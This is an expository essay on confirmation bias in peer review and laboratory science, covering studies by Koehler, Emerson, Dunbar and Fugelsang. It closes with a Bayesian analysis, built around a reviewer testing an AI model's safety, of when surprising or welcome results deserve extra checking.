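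The students rated research reports as better when the results agreed with the beliefs Koehler had given them. This agreement effect, the tendency to rate a study's quality higher when its result matches one's prior belief, depended on how strong the belief was. Because Koehler had planted the beliefs, the students could not have formed them by noticing over the years that one side did better research. The students also probably had little personal stake in beliefs they had just acquired, so an agreement effect may not require wanting the belief to be true.

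Koehler's second experiment used scientists who had held their beliefs for years. He sent a report of an invented experiment on extrasensory perception to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, using addresses from the organizations they belonged to. The invented experiment was a ganzfeld study, in which one person tries to send an image mentally to another in mild sensory isolation. Koehler varied whether the results supported telepathy and how good the study was, for instance by changing how the researchers randomized the images and how well they separated the sender from the receiver.

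About 74 parapsychologists and 39 sceptics replied. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the research, both groups gave better ratings to studies that supported their own view. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The reply rates were 38% and 30%, so the people who answered may have been those with the strongest feelings about telepathy.

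The written comments were less one-sided than the ratings. Most were negative whatever the quality of the study. The sceptics criticized the well-designed study less than the badly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticized both about equally. Yet the sceptics' ratings depended slightly more on the result, so reviewers can recognize good methods and still rate a study lower because of its findings.

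Kaplan (2009), in *Effect of Belief Bias on the Development of Undergraduate Students’ Reasoning*, reports that the difference between ratings in Koehler's first experiment did not come from harsh criticism of the disagreeable reports. Koehler concluded that scientists tend to assume a study with an agreeable result was done properly, and start to doubt a study only when its result surprises them. This explanation is close to the idea of a reader who stops checking too soon. Koehler also argued that an agreement effect can be rational.

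Kaplan saw something similar in interviews with ten undergraduates who had taken a statistics course. She showed them a trial of a heart medicine, a study of diet and a ganzfeld experiment on telepathy. None raised the design of the first two studies unprompted, but they readily questioned the design of the third, which nearly all found hard to believe. It found evidence of telepathy when the sender watched short films but not when the sender looked at still pictures. Students who doubted telepathy objected to the positive result, mainly because the receiver had only four images to choose from. Two who believed in telepathy objected to the negative result, because inexperienced receivers might have diluted the effect.

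The three studies had different designs, so they may have deserved different criticism, and ten students is a very small sample. But one detail suggests that some of the objections were not the real reason for doubt. One student thought that the receiver should have had 30 images to choose from. Kaplan calculated that in such a trial with 450 attempts, a success rate of only 6% would be as statistically convincing as the original result. Students who said what success rate would persuade them named figures between 45% and 95%, so meeting the objection would probably not have changed their minds.

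Several other experiments found an agreement effect among psychologists. In 1970, Goodstein and Brazis sent psychologists different versions of a summary of a study of astrology. The psychologists thought the study was better designed when it found no evidence for astrology than when it supported it. In 1975, Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz used a manuscript on the mental health of student political activists, and the more liberal referees preferred the version with results favorable to the activists. Hergovich, Schott and Burger reported in 2010 that psychologists' ratings of research abstracts depended on the topic and the conclusion.

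Scientific training does not seem to remove the effect. In *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations*, Doebel and Hassani (2023) asked undergraduates and psychological scientists to evaluate hypothetical findings. Prior beliefs swayed both groups, but they swayed the scientists more, even though only the scientists (graduate students and faculty) could tell when an experimental result was weak. Taber and Lodge's most knowledgeable students showed the same combination of skill and bias. However, Doebel and Hassani presented their results as a conference poster and published only a brief summary.

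In most of these experiments, people rated a short description that contained no planted error. Masnick and Zimmerman, in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 people to predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those who predicted correctly rated the methods more highly and the results as more important and more interesting. The higher ratings for importance and interest suggest that people may simply like everything about a study that proves them right, so the higher ratings for methods may not mean that they checked the study less carefully.

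### Errors in a trial that found no difference

Mahoney's contrary result was as clear as his congenial one. Journals are most often accused of neglecting a different kind of result, one that shows no detectable effect. A referee with no theory about the treatment might still prefer a study that found an effect, perhaps because one that found nothing seems dull or inconclusive. Mahoney's mixed results received poor reviews whichever side the discussion took, so his referees may also have disliked unclear results.

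Emerson, Warme and colleagues tested for such a preference at two orthopaedic journals in 2008 and 2009, and published the results in 2010. They invented a trial of antibiotics for patients having joint replacements or spine surgery. All the patients received a dose before the operation, and half also received antibiotics for 24 hours afterwards. In one version of the manuscript, one treatment prevented more infections, and in the other, neither was clearly better.

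Science News' *Journal bias* reports that the researchers chose this subject because surgeons were still debating which treatment to use, so either result would have mattered to patients. They put the same five subtle errors in the same places in both versions. The reviewers knew they might receive a test manuscript during the year and could opt out, but nobody told them which manuscript it was.

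The researchers assigned 238 reviewers at random to one of the versions, and 210 returned a review.

| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of errors found, out of 5 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average rating of the methods | 8.24 | 7.53 |

All three differences were statistically significant, as *Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, also notes. This is much stronger evidence than Mahoney's accidental test, because there were about three times as many reviewers and the researchers planned the test, planting five errors for each reviewer to find.

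Reviewers found about 8% of the errors in the positive version and 17% in the no-difference version. They found twice as many in the no-difference version, but still missed five out of six. If a journal used two independent reviewers, both would miss any given error about 84% of the time in the positive version and 69% of the time in the no-difference version.

The preference for positive results was stronger at *The Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, where 98% of reviewers recommended the positive version and 71% recommended the other. At *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*, the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

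One could defend the extra checking. A trial can find no difference because the treatments work equally well or because it was too small or too badly run to detect a difference, so reviewers have a reason to look again at its methods. Seth Leopold, who led the team, argued that reviewers might fairly find the no-difference version less interesting but should still have rated its methods as highly as the positive version's. That seems right for the ratings. As for the number of errors found, the strongest criticism is that reviewers checked the positive version too little, since an error in a positive trial can also lead surgeons to give patients the wrong treatment.

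### Can reviewers be generous without missing more errors?

Reviewers who rate a manuscript more highly do not always find fewer errors in it. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) describes a similar experiment with 119 reviewers at an orthopaedic journal. The manuscript again contained five subtle errors, but this time every reviewer saw the same results. Some reviewers could see that the authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons from prominent institutions, while others could not see who wrote it.

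When reviewers could see the famous names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% when the names were hidden. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods more highly. The researchers detected no difference in the number of errors the two groups found.

Without Emerson's error counts, and to a lesser extent Mahoney's, the higher ratings for studies that agreed with reviewers' views could simply mean that reviewers checked every manuscript the same way but forgave more in the ones they liked.

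Reviewers may also find more or fewer errors for reasons unrelated to a paper's result. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an experiment in which Scandinavian reviewers read the same paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version as stronger and missed more of its planted errors. They may have been too impressed by English, or may have found mistakes harder to spot in a foreign language. This problem did not arise in Emerson's study, because the two versions of the manuscript had the same wording apart from the findings.

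### Results that fit a theory and results that are merely positive

Emerson's experiment does not show that reviewers look harder at results that contradict their own beliefs. The researchers did not vary what reviewers believed about antibiotics, and surgeons disagreed about whether one dose was enough. A surgeon who already thought it was could have welcomed a trial in which longer treatment made no difference. Some of the reviewers who caught more errors in the no-difference version may therefore have liked its conclusion.

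Koehler's sceptics gave higher marks to a study that found no evidence of telepathy than to one that found some. If scientists simply preferred positive results, the sceptics would have done the opposite. The psychologists who read about astrology in 1970 also preferred the study that found no evidence for it. Whether a result fits people's views can therefore matter more than whether it is positive, at least when those views are strong.

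The two preferences usually work in the same direction, because most researchers test for effects they expect to find. A study that finds nothing disappoints both the reviewer who believes in the effect and the reviewer who likes clear findings. The preferences conflict when a field expects or hopes for a null result, as in a test for a drug's side effects. A reviewer who wants the drug to be safe would welcome a study that found no side effects, but Emerson's experiment gives no direct evidence of how carefully that reviewer would check it. Koehler's sceptics are the better comparison, but he measured only their ratings and comments.

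### Smaller effects and null results

Later work has found smaller effects. In 2015, Elson, Huff and Utz added an invented abstract to the real submissions to a psychology conference they were organizing, and published the experiment in 2020 as *Metascience on Peer Review*. Each of 127 reviewers saw a version that reported either a statistically significant or a non-significant result and presented the study as either original work or a replication.

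Neuroskeptic's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* reports that reviewers scored the version of an abstract with significant results about 1 point higher on a ten-point scale, a barely significant difference (p = 0.039). Reviewers rated original studies and replications about the same. Elson and colleagues thought the preference was too small to have much influenced which abstracts the conference accepted.

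The effect could have been larger in this experiment than at a journal, because a 300-word abstract gives reviewers little to judge except the result. It could also have been smaller, because the reviewers may have been unusually aware that journals neglect null results. The conference organizers were known for supporting open science and had invited Neuroskeptic, a pseudonymous blogger who often writes about that problem, to give the keynote speech. An abstract is also too short to test how many errors reviewers would find in a full paper.

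Records of real submissions cover far more decisions, although their results are not randomly assigned. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) used data on manuscripts submitted to a journal. Reviewers gave better recommendations to papers with statistically significant results, but too many results were already bunched around the significance threshold at submission. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results before review. Overall, peer review hardly changed the distribution of results. Reviewers at this journal may well have preferred significant results, but they did not cause most of the imbalance in what it published.

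Studies of medical journals have found similar null results. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (2002) followed controlled trials submitted to *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, between February 1996 and August 1999. Trials with positive results were not significantly more likely to be published. *Role of Editorial and Peer Review Processes in Publication Bias* examined drug trials submitted to eight European journals and also found no clear advantage for those with positive results.

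These findings contradict Emerson's less directly than they seem to. Authors often decide not to submit negative results, so the negative trials that reach a journal may be better than the positive ones, and equal acceptance rates could then hide a bias against them. The study of eight journals also looked at the editorial process as a whole rather than at the reviewers separately, and an editor who knows that reviewers are hard on negative results can overrule them. Finally, a journal could accept both kinds of trial equally often while catching fewer errors in the positive ones.

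Randomized tests of reviewers remain uncommon. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of work published through 2025, notes that researchers have rarely studied peer review in ways that can establish causes.

A 2025 paper, *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, asked authors to rate the reviews that their own papers had received. On a seven-point scale, authors rated reviews that recommended acceptance an average of 1.4 points higher than reviews that recommended rejection. They also thought that the favourable reviewers had understood the paper better and supported their comments better. The authors had nothing to gain from these ratings, which had no effect on the reviewers or on whether the paper was accepted.

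The researchers compared matched pairs, but a favourable review and an unfavourable one contain different comments, so this comparison is less controlled than one between two copies of the same manuscript. Authors also know their own papers well and may be right that a hostile reviewer misread them. But this is one of the few cases in research evaluation where we can tell what the people judging the evidence want, since an author who submits a paper presumably hopes it will be accepted.

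## What do scientists in working laboratories do with unexpected results?

When a result surprises scientists, they usually suspect the method, run more experiments, and reconsider their theory if the surprise recurs. They spend far less time on results that match their predictions. Psychologists know this mainly from recordings made in a few laboratories before peer review, when the scientists were still deciding whether a result was real.

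### A year of laboratory meetings

In 1991 and 1992, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year inside four leading molecular biology laboratories at an American university. He spent the first four months getting to know the scientists, and noticed that many of their new ideas came up at the weekly meeting, where one member of the laboratory presents recent results and the others question them (*How scientists think*, 1997).

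Before a meeting, Dunbar asked the presenter what the hypotheses were and what the data seemed to mean. He recorded the meeting, then interviewed the presenter again to see whether the discussion had changed anything. Coders divided the transcripts into statements about a clause long and classified each by what the speaker was doing, such as drawing an analogy or proposing an explanation.

Recordings are useful because scientists remember their own reasoning badly. In *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories* (1997), Dunbar reports that scientists had forgotten key steps only two days after a meeting or a discovery, and that the transcripts surprised them. Interviews and notebooks would therefore miss much of how a laboratory comes to believe or dismiss a result.

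### Surprises in one immunology laboratory

Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker analyzed four meetings of the largest laboratory, an immunology group with 22 postdoctoral researchers. The presenters reported 70 findings. In his chapter, Dunbar classes 22 as expected, 18 as unexpected and 30 as exploratory, meaning the scientist had made no prediction. The rest of the group interacted with the presenter 23 times about expected findings and 176 times about unexpected ones.

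These counts need a correction. Baker's master's thesis, *How Scientists Reason* (1994), covers the same 70 findings but lists 27 as unexpected and 21 as exploratory. The nine that differ seem to be surprises for which she could not identify a prior hypothesis. The 176 interactions belong to her 27 unexpected findings, so each of these drew about 6.5 interactions on average, while each expected finding drew about one. An interaction about two findings counted twice. Four to ten of the surprises drew much of the discussion.

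The table gives Baker's totals for presenters and colleagues together. A passage is a run of statements in which somebody reasons about one finding.

| | Expected findings | Unexpected findings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 22 | 27 |
| Interactions with the group | 23 | 176 |
| Passages that built theory | 33 | 161 |
| Passages that explained the finding away | 9 | 18 |
| New hypotheses | 0 | 41 |

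Explaining a finding away meant discounting it, for instance by arguing that somebody had done the experiment incorrectly. Among passages that either built theory or explained a finding away, the share that explained it away was 10% for unexpected findings and 21% for expected ones. Even when no colleague prompted them, presenters reasoned about unexpected findings in 87 passages and about expected ones in 34.

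An unexpected finding does not always contradict the scientist's hypothesis. One scientist predicted that a molecule would protect animals from radiation, and it protected them much better than he expected. Of the 18 surprises for which the presenter had a hypothesis, 8 differed from the prediction only in size and 10 contradicted the hypothesis. The scientists proposed new hypotheses after 4 of the 8 and 8 of the 10, a difference that was not statistically significant.

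The coders recorded each proposed mechanism in three parts (what acts, what it does and what it acts on) and counted a new hypothesis when one part changed, so even a small revision could qualify. It counted no matter who in the room proposed it or whether anyone accepted it. In four meetings, the scientists entirely abandoned a theory only twice.

These results surprised psychologists, who had mostly watched people ignore awkward evidence in artificial puzzles. Chinn and Brewer (1993) had listed seven ways of responding to data that do not fit a theory, from ignoring them to changing the theory. Baker rarely saw the scientists ignore a finding, reject it or reinterpret it to fit. But Dunbar found that they did ignore a surprise if it came early in a project and concerned only an auxiliary assumption, made to get the experiment to work. They paid attention to early surprises that challenged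 a central assumption of the field, and to late surprises of either kind. He gives no counts for this pattern.

### Blaming the method first

Fugelsang, Stein, Green and Dunbar (2004), in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*, analyzed 12 meetings, four from each of three molecular biology laboratories. The scientists reported 417 results from 165 experiments, and more than half (223) were inconsistent with their predictions.

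For 196 of the 223 inconsistent results, the scientists first looked for a fault in the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature. They explained the other 27 theoretically, by drawing on an existing model or revising one. They followed up 154 of the 223, using the same method, a modified one, or similar control conditions. The inconsistent result appeared again in 84 cases, and by then the scientists' explanations had changed.

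| | Results | Blamed the method | Offered a theoretical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 223 | 196 (88%) | 27 (12%) |
| After the result appeared again | 84 | 33 (39%) | 51 (61%) |

In interviews after the meetings, the scientists justified their initial doubt by pointing out how often experiments go wrong. The follow-ups partly support this, since 70 of the 154 unexpected results did not reappear. Some of the 70 may not have been mistakes, because a modified method can give a different result for other reasons. Whether it is reasonable to suspect the method first also depends on how probable the prediction was.

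A faulty reagent can produce the same wrong result every time, so scientists who still blamed the method after repeating an experiment were not necessarily being stubborn. Some of the 33 methodological explanations they kept after a repetition were probably correct.

Nobody followed up the other 69 surprises during the recordings. If the same share of these were repeatable, the scientists left about 38 repeatable surprises unexplored. The true number may be lower, because the scientists presumably followed up the results that looked most credible, and they may have returned to some of the others later.

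### An experiment with red and blue pills

Recordings cannot show what would have happened if the same scientist had held a different theory. Fugelsang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 32 people, mostly young women, judged whether a red pill made patients happy. Participants first read a theory about the pill. In the plausible version, the pill was an antidepressant that raised serotonin in the brain. In the implausible version, it stopped bacteria from multiplying and had no direct link to mood. In a neutral version, its ingredients were unknown.

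Participants then saw 40 patients, one at a time, who had taken a red or a blue pill and either became happy or did not. After every ten patients, they rated how probable it was that the red pill caused happiness, from 1 to 5. The experimenters measured the strength of the evidence as

ΔP = P(happy | red pill) − P(happy | blue pill)

and set it at 0.7 for strong evidence and 0.3 for weak evidence. Each participant judged both kinds of evidence under all three theories.

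Participants rated the pill 2.03 points higher after strong evidence than after weak evidence when the theory was plausible, but only 1.27 points higher when it was implausible. They had partly discounted strong evidence for a pill that seemed unlikely to work. The theory's effect was statistically reliable after 10, 20 and 30 patients but not after 40, because participants who had read the implausible theory responded more to the evidence as it accumulated.

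People mostly discounted results that were better than the theory predicted. They quickly accepted weak results for a pill that should have worked, but needed to see more patients before accepting strong results for a pill that should not have. Both kinds of result were inconsistent with the theory, so inconsistency alone does not explain how much evidence people wanted.

The experiment supports the idea that repetition can overcome an initial doubt, but it resembles laboratory work less than it appears to. Participants could not repair the method or design a better test, and their careers did not depend on the results for the red pill.

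### Why do the two laboratory studies seem to disagree?

Dunbar wrote in 1997 that scientists made little attempt to explain surprises away. In 2004 he and his colleagues reported that scientists initially blamed the method for 88% of inconsistent results. The definition of explaining away cannot account for the difference, because Baker's definition also covered complaints about how the experiment was done.

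The choice of laboratory probably accounts for part of it. Dunbar and Baker picked the immunology group because it had produced plenty of both expected and unexpected findings. Baker also selected one of the two presenters for having made an important discovery at one of his meetings, and that choice would tend to increase the amount of theory-building. The three laboratories in the 2004 study were much smaller and apparently did not include the immunology group. Many of their experiments tested new techniques, and a surprise in such an experiment most naturally suggests that the technique failed.

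Another difference is that Baker counted passages of reasoning, while Fugelsang and colleagues counted results. Suppose a presenter dismisses nine surprises as mistakes, in one passage each, then spends 90 passages building a theory about a tenth. Theory-building makes up 91% of the passages, but the presenter has offered a theoretical explanation for only 10% of the surprises. The studies' actual figures were similar, at 90% and 12%.

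This cannot be the whole explanation. Baker also counted individual findings, and 14 of her 27 surprises (52%) led to at least one new hypothesis, still far more than 12%.

The remaining gap might exist because the immunologists had already repeated many of their surprising experiments before presenting them. If so, Baker's findings should resemble the 84 repeated results in the later study, for which scientists offered theoretical explanations 61% of the time, and her 52% is much closer to that figure. She also describes a scientist who responded to an awkward result by trying another technique, and gave up his theory only when the second technique failed to support it. But neither study reports how many of the immunologists' surprises had appeared more than once, so this explanation remains untested.

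The 2004 study is better evidence of how scientists first react to an unexpected result, since it covers three laboratories and separates a result's first appearance from its repetitions. It is consistent with the earlier finding that surprises attract most of the discussion, because searching for an error such as a wrong incubation temperature is also a way of paying attention to a result, and scientists seldom did this for expected results.

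### Scientists looking at their own data

At laboratory meetings, colleagues may press a presenter to discuss results he would otherwise pass over. In the laboratory that studied HIV, Dunbar recorded a talk in which a researcher drew 11 general conclusions from five sets of findings. His colleagues narrowed, expanded, replaced or discarded seven of those conclusions.

Scientists working alone or in pairs also pay attention to surprises. For *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, Trickett, Trafton and colleagues filmed two astronomers studying a ring-shaped galaxy together and a physicist working alone on the output of a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. All three were analyzing their own data, and the researchers told them to work as if the camera were not there.

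The researchers classed each feature that the scientists remarked on as anomalous or expected, then counted how often the scientists mentioned it again during the same stretch of work. The astronomers returned to an anomaly 7.6 times on average and to an expected feature 1.5 times. The physicist's averages were 3.0 and 1.25. He believed his model was correct, so he had a reason to pass over whatever did not fit, but he still paid more attention to the anomalies.

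The astronomers also seem to have used different evidence for the two kinds of feature. They discussed five hypotheses about anomalies in some detail, and for four of these they looked for evidence in the images on the screen. They discussed only two hypotheses about expected features, and used theory to support both. There are very few cases here, but they suggest that a mistake could survive in an expected feature because the astronomers explained it without going back to the data.

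In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton again found that scientists paid more immediate attention to anomalies and kept returning to them, sometimes over long periods. These scientists worked alone or in pairs, so the habit does not depend on a large group of critics.

Scientists in other fields respond similarly. Trickett and colleagues describe a 2000 experiment in which Alberdi, Sleeman and Korpi asked expert botanists to work out what category a set of plants belonged to, then showed them a plant that did not fit. The botanists paid attention to this plant but, unlike the astronomers, they mainly searched their theoretical knowledge for a new category that would include it.

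Mitroff's interviews with scientists in the 1970s suggested that they favour evidence for their own theories. The recordings do not refute this, because people can examine an anomaly closely and still protect their theory, and because the recording of the astronomers covers only 53 minutes of work.

### The results that matched

Fugelsang and colleagues counted 194 results that matched the scientists' predictions. After these, the scientists typically went straight to the next planned experiment. Fugelsang and colleagues report how many of the inconsistent results the scientists tested again and how many of those reappeared. They give no such figures for the consistent results, so nobody knows how many of those were wrong.

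Some expected results were probably also caused by mistakes. A wrong incubation temperature can push a result towards a prediction as well as away from it, much as Nichols and Hull's arithmetic mistakes brought their measurement of light pressure into line with theory. The scientists' own explanation, that experiments often go wrong, is also a reason to repeat at least some of the results they expected.

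Dunbar describes a sequence of reasoning that would let such errors go unnoticed. Scientists first try to classify a result using concepts they already have, and if it fits, they often need no further explanation. They try to construct a chain of causes only when the result does not fit, and they propose a new concept if that fails too. Someone is most likely to ask about the temperature during a search for causes, which a result that fits may never prompt.

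Scientists sometimes doubted expected results too. The immunologists discussed expected results much less than unexpected ones, but they spent a larger share of that discussion, nine passages, explaining the results away. An error in an expected result may also come to light later, when an experiment that relies on it fails. The researchers would have counted that failure as an unexpected result, and their totals would not link it to the earlier error.

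Controls help scientists check welcome and unwelcome results more evenly. Baker and Dunbar (1996), in *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*, analyzed a meeting at a Canadian immunology laboratory, where a graduate student was having trouble with a technique that shows which cells in a tissue bind to a molecular probe. She planned to test only the tissue that interested her. The head of the laboratory told her to include one set of cells known to give a signal and another known to give none. Without them, she could not tell whether a failure to bind meant that her hypothesis was wrong or that the technique had not worked.

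Scientists choose controls before they see the result, so a control can expose a fault in a welcome result just as well as in an unwelcome one, but they still have to act on what it shows. Baker found that when a surprise in a main experimental condition contradicted the immunologists' theory, they always formed hypotheses about it. They did so for far fewer of the surprises in control conditions. Baker warned that ignoring a surprising control result could lead a scientist to draw a false conclusion from the main experiment.

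The head of the Canadian laboratory also said that most experiments are done a few times before they produce a good result. That is sensible advice for someone learning a difficult technique, if the controls determine what counts as good. Otherwise it means repeating the experiment until the result looks right.

### Surprising results can be welcome

These researchers all classified results by whether the scientists had predicted them, not by whether the scientists wanted them, and an unexpected result can be welcome. In the immunology laboratory, a postdoctoral researcher was studying two sets of immune cells, one that caused a heart disease and one that caused a joint disease. He expected each set to travel to its own organ, but he found both sets in both places. He was excited as well as surprised. His colleagues worked out that entering an organ and starting a disease there must be separate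 processes, and the whole room shouted when they realized this.

An expected result can equally be unwelcome, as when a scientist correctly predicts that a promising effect will vanish in a better experiment.

The immunologists may also have had less to lose than most people who receive bad news. Baker thought they were rarely committed to any one theory, partly because many of their theories were still vague enough to modify easily. The scientist most reluctant to give up a theory had one that was fully worked out. The immunologists' openness may therefore be a poor guide to how laboratories behave when their reputation or funding depends on a particular answer.

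Baker did see signs that scientists' aims affect which surprises they pursue. One researcher left a finding with broad theoretical implications largely unexplored because he was looking for a cure. She suggested that scientists are also more likely to follow up a surprise that promises a discovery or a financial reward, and less likely if the only available methods are expensive. These are choices about what to study next, and a scientist can drop a finding without doubting it. To find out whether scientists check disappointing results more carefully, an observer would have to ask them before each experiment which result they hoped for as well as which they expected.

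## When is it reasonable to check a surprising result harder?

Checking a surprising result harder is reasonable when the surprise suggests that something went wrong with the test. The molecular biologists who blamed their methods first had good reason to, since nearly half of the surprises they followed up did not reappear. But people can doubt a result for good reasons and still give it too little weight. The consequences of a mistake are a separate reason for checking, and sometimes they justify checking the result everybody expected.

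### How a surprise lowers trust in a test

Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that an AI model is safe. A test of the model has an 80% chance of being sound, and a sound test always gives the right answer. A faulty test returns "safe" or "unsafe" at random.

The test can return "unsafe" because it is sound and the model is unsafe, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, or because it is faulty and happens to return "unsafe", which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the test is sound given an "unsafe" result is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10), or 0.44. A sound test returns "safe" with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance that the test is sound given a "safe" result is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.10), or 0.88.

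| | Before the test | After "safe" | After "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test is sound | 80% | 88% | 44% |
| Chance that the model is unsafe | 10% | 1% | 50% |

More generally, let s be the chance that the test is sound and p the reviewer's prior belief in whatever the test reports. Then

P(sound | result) = s × p / (s × p + (1 − s) / 2)

This is lower than s whenever p is below one half. So a result the reviewer thought unlikely lowers her trust in the test, and one she expected raises it.

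The calculation does not depend on what anyone hopes is true. A reviewer who hopes to release the model and a competitor who hopes it will fail should get the same figures if they started with the same beliefs.

Philosophers of science call the underlying difficulty Duhem's problem. An experiment always tests a claim together with assumptions about the method, so a bad result does not show which of them is wrong. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, uses probabilities to work out how much confidence to lose in each assumption. In the example, an "unsafe" result rules out the combination of a safe model and a sound test, so the reviewer should lose confidence in both.

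### Doubting a result without dismissing it

After an "unsafe" result, the reviewer thinks the test was probably faulty, but she would be wrong to discard the finding, because the chance that the model is unsafe has risen from 10% to about 50%. There is a 44% chance that the test was sound, in which case the model is certainly unsafe, and a 56% chance that it was faulty, in which case the risk is still 10%.

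A subtler mistake is to count the prior belief twice. The reviewer lowers her trust in the test from 80% to 44% because she thinks the model is safe. She then uses 44% as the chance that the test is sound and weighs the result against her 90% belief that the model is safe. This gives a 22% chance that the model is unsafe, less than half the correct figure. The 44% already takes her prior belief into account, so she should not have used that belief again.

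Lord and his colleagues' students judged studies more kindly when they agreed with the findings, and their existing belief supposedly justified this. In a passage quoted by MacCoun (1998) in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, Lord and his colleagues objected mainly that the students then used those judgements to strengthen the same belief.

The distinction may also help explain why people rate evidence so unevenly yet seldom become more extreme. Suppose two independent tests like the one above disagree about the model. The reviewer should think that the test that returned "safe" has an 80% chance of being sound and the other only a 9% chance. But the two results cancel out, so she should still put the risk at 10%. Her ratings of the tests would look very biased, although her belief about the model had not changed.

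Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, found a similar combination among 124 students in San Diego. The students gave their opinions on six issues, such as animal testing and school uniforms. They then read six arguments in favour on one issue, six against on another, and three of each on a third. They rated arguments for their own side as stronger, but on average their opinions still moved towards the one-sided arguments and did not change after the mixed ones. Rating an argument's strength is not quite the same as estimating whether a test is sound, so the study matches the calculation only loosely. The result suggests that rating one side's arguments as stronger is weak evidence that a person's beliefs respond more to that side's arguments.

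### When is an agreement effect defensible?

Koehler defended agreement effects on Bayesian grounds. A scientist who is confident of a theory and thinks that good studies usually get the right answer can treat a study's result as evidence about its quality. In the example, the effect would be smaller if the reviewer were less confident. If she were only 60% sure that the model was safe, her trust in the test should be 83% after "safe" and 76% after "unsafe", instead of 88% and 44%. Among Koehler's graduate students, the effect was likewise larger in those to whom he had given stronger beliefs.

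The argument works only if sound studies are more likely to be right than faulty ones. Otherwise a wrong-looking answer would not be evidence of a faulty method. The reader must also judge the strength of the evidence properly and combine that judgement consistently with the prior belief. MacCoun doubts that people usually do this, because many experiments seem to find the bias in how people judge the strength of the evidence.

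The prior belief needs good grounds too. Edwards and Smith describe a reader who can either accept an argument or search it for a fallacy. The search is worth the effort only if a fallacy is likely, and a fallacy is more likely when the conclusion is improbable. They think it is therefore rational to search only the arguments one disagrees with, provided one's beliefs were soundly formed, but they doubt that many people formed their views on abortion or gay rights that way. Their participants also often repeated one objection in different words, which adds nothing to the case against an argument.

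Koehler's defence applies best to faults that the reader cannot see. A surprising result is a reason to suspect a contaminated sample or a mistake in the data, because the report might not mention either. It is no reason to think that a sample of a stated size is smaller than it is. The defence therefore doesn't cover the lower rating that caffeine drinkers gave to the sample size in an unwelcome study.

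### How the cost of errors changes what to check

The calculation so far concerns only what the reviewer should believe. She also has to decide whether to release the model, and a wrong decision in one direction may do much more harm than a wrong decision in the other. Let A be the cost of releasing an unsafe model and B the cost of holding back a safe one. MacCoun gives a standard formula for such decisions, under which the reviewer should release the model only if

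P(safe) > A / (A + B)

A check is useful only if it could change the decision. In the table, checking a test reveals for certain whether it was faulty. If it was, the chance that the model is safe goes back to 90%.

| | Releasing an unsafe model costs 5 times as much | Releasing an unsafe model costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed for release | 83% | 95% |
| No test (90% safe) | Release | Hold back |
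| "Safe" result (99% safe) | Release | Release |
| "Safe" result, test found faulty (90% safe) | Release | Hold back |
| "Unsafe" result (50% safe) | Hold back | Hold back |
| "Unsafe" result, test found faulty (90% safe) | Release | Hold back |

When releasing an unsafe model costs five times as much as holding back a safe one, only a check of the "unsafe" result can change the decision. When it costs 20 times as much, only a check of the "safe" result can. In this example, the reviewer should check the "safe" result harder if

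A / B > P(safe) / P(unsafe)

where the probabilities are those from before the test. Here the right-hand side is 9. It is therefore not enough for the release of an unsafe model to be the worse mistake. It has to be so much worse that the reviewer would not release the model without a good result, because then the release depends on that result being sound.

Real checks take time and miss some faults, which makes it harder to decide which results to check. The test behind a "safe" result has a 12% chance of being faulty, compared with 56% for an "unsafe" result, so most checks of "safe" results will find nothing wrong. "Safe" results can still be worth checking if one bad release would do enough damage.

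MacCoun adds that when one kind of error is worse than the other, this can justify a different standard of proof for a yes-or-no decision, but not a different reading of how strong the evidence is. A reviewer who fears a bad release can demand 95% confidence that a release is safe before she approves it. But if an "unsafe" result raises the risk to 50%, her fear doesn't justify saying it raises the risk to 80%. Likewise, a colleague who fears delay can accept a lower level of confidence, but can't treat the "unsafe" result as weaker evidence than it is.

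### Is it rational to search hostile evidence for faults?

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that searching for faults in evidence against your beliefs can be reasonable if you actually find them. He imagines two versions of Cebes, one of Socrates' companions, who is sure that the soul is not immortal and hears Socrates argue that it is. One Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must be flawed somewhere. The other also suspects a flaw, but he examines the argument more closely than he otherwise would and discovers that Socrates has used a word in two senses. Both keep their belief, but only the second can say what is wrong with the argument.

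The first Cebes is a dogmatist. He reasons that if he has good reason to believe a claim, any evidence against it must be misleading, so he can ignore it. This argument is harder to refute than it looks, but Kelly accepts the philosopher Gilbert Harman's answer that the new evidence may remove the good reason for believing the claim, and with it the reason for calling the evidence misleading. The reviewer who keeps her old figure of 10% after an "unsafe" result makes the dogmatist's mistake.

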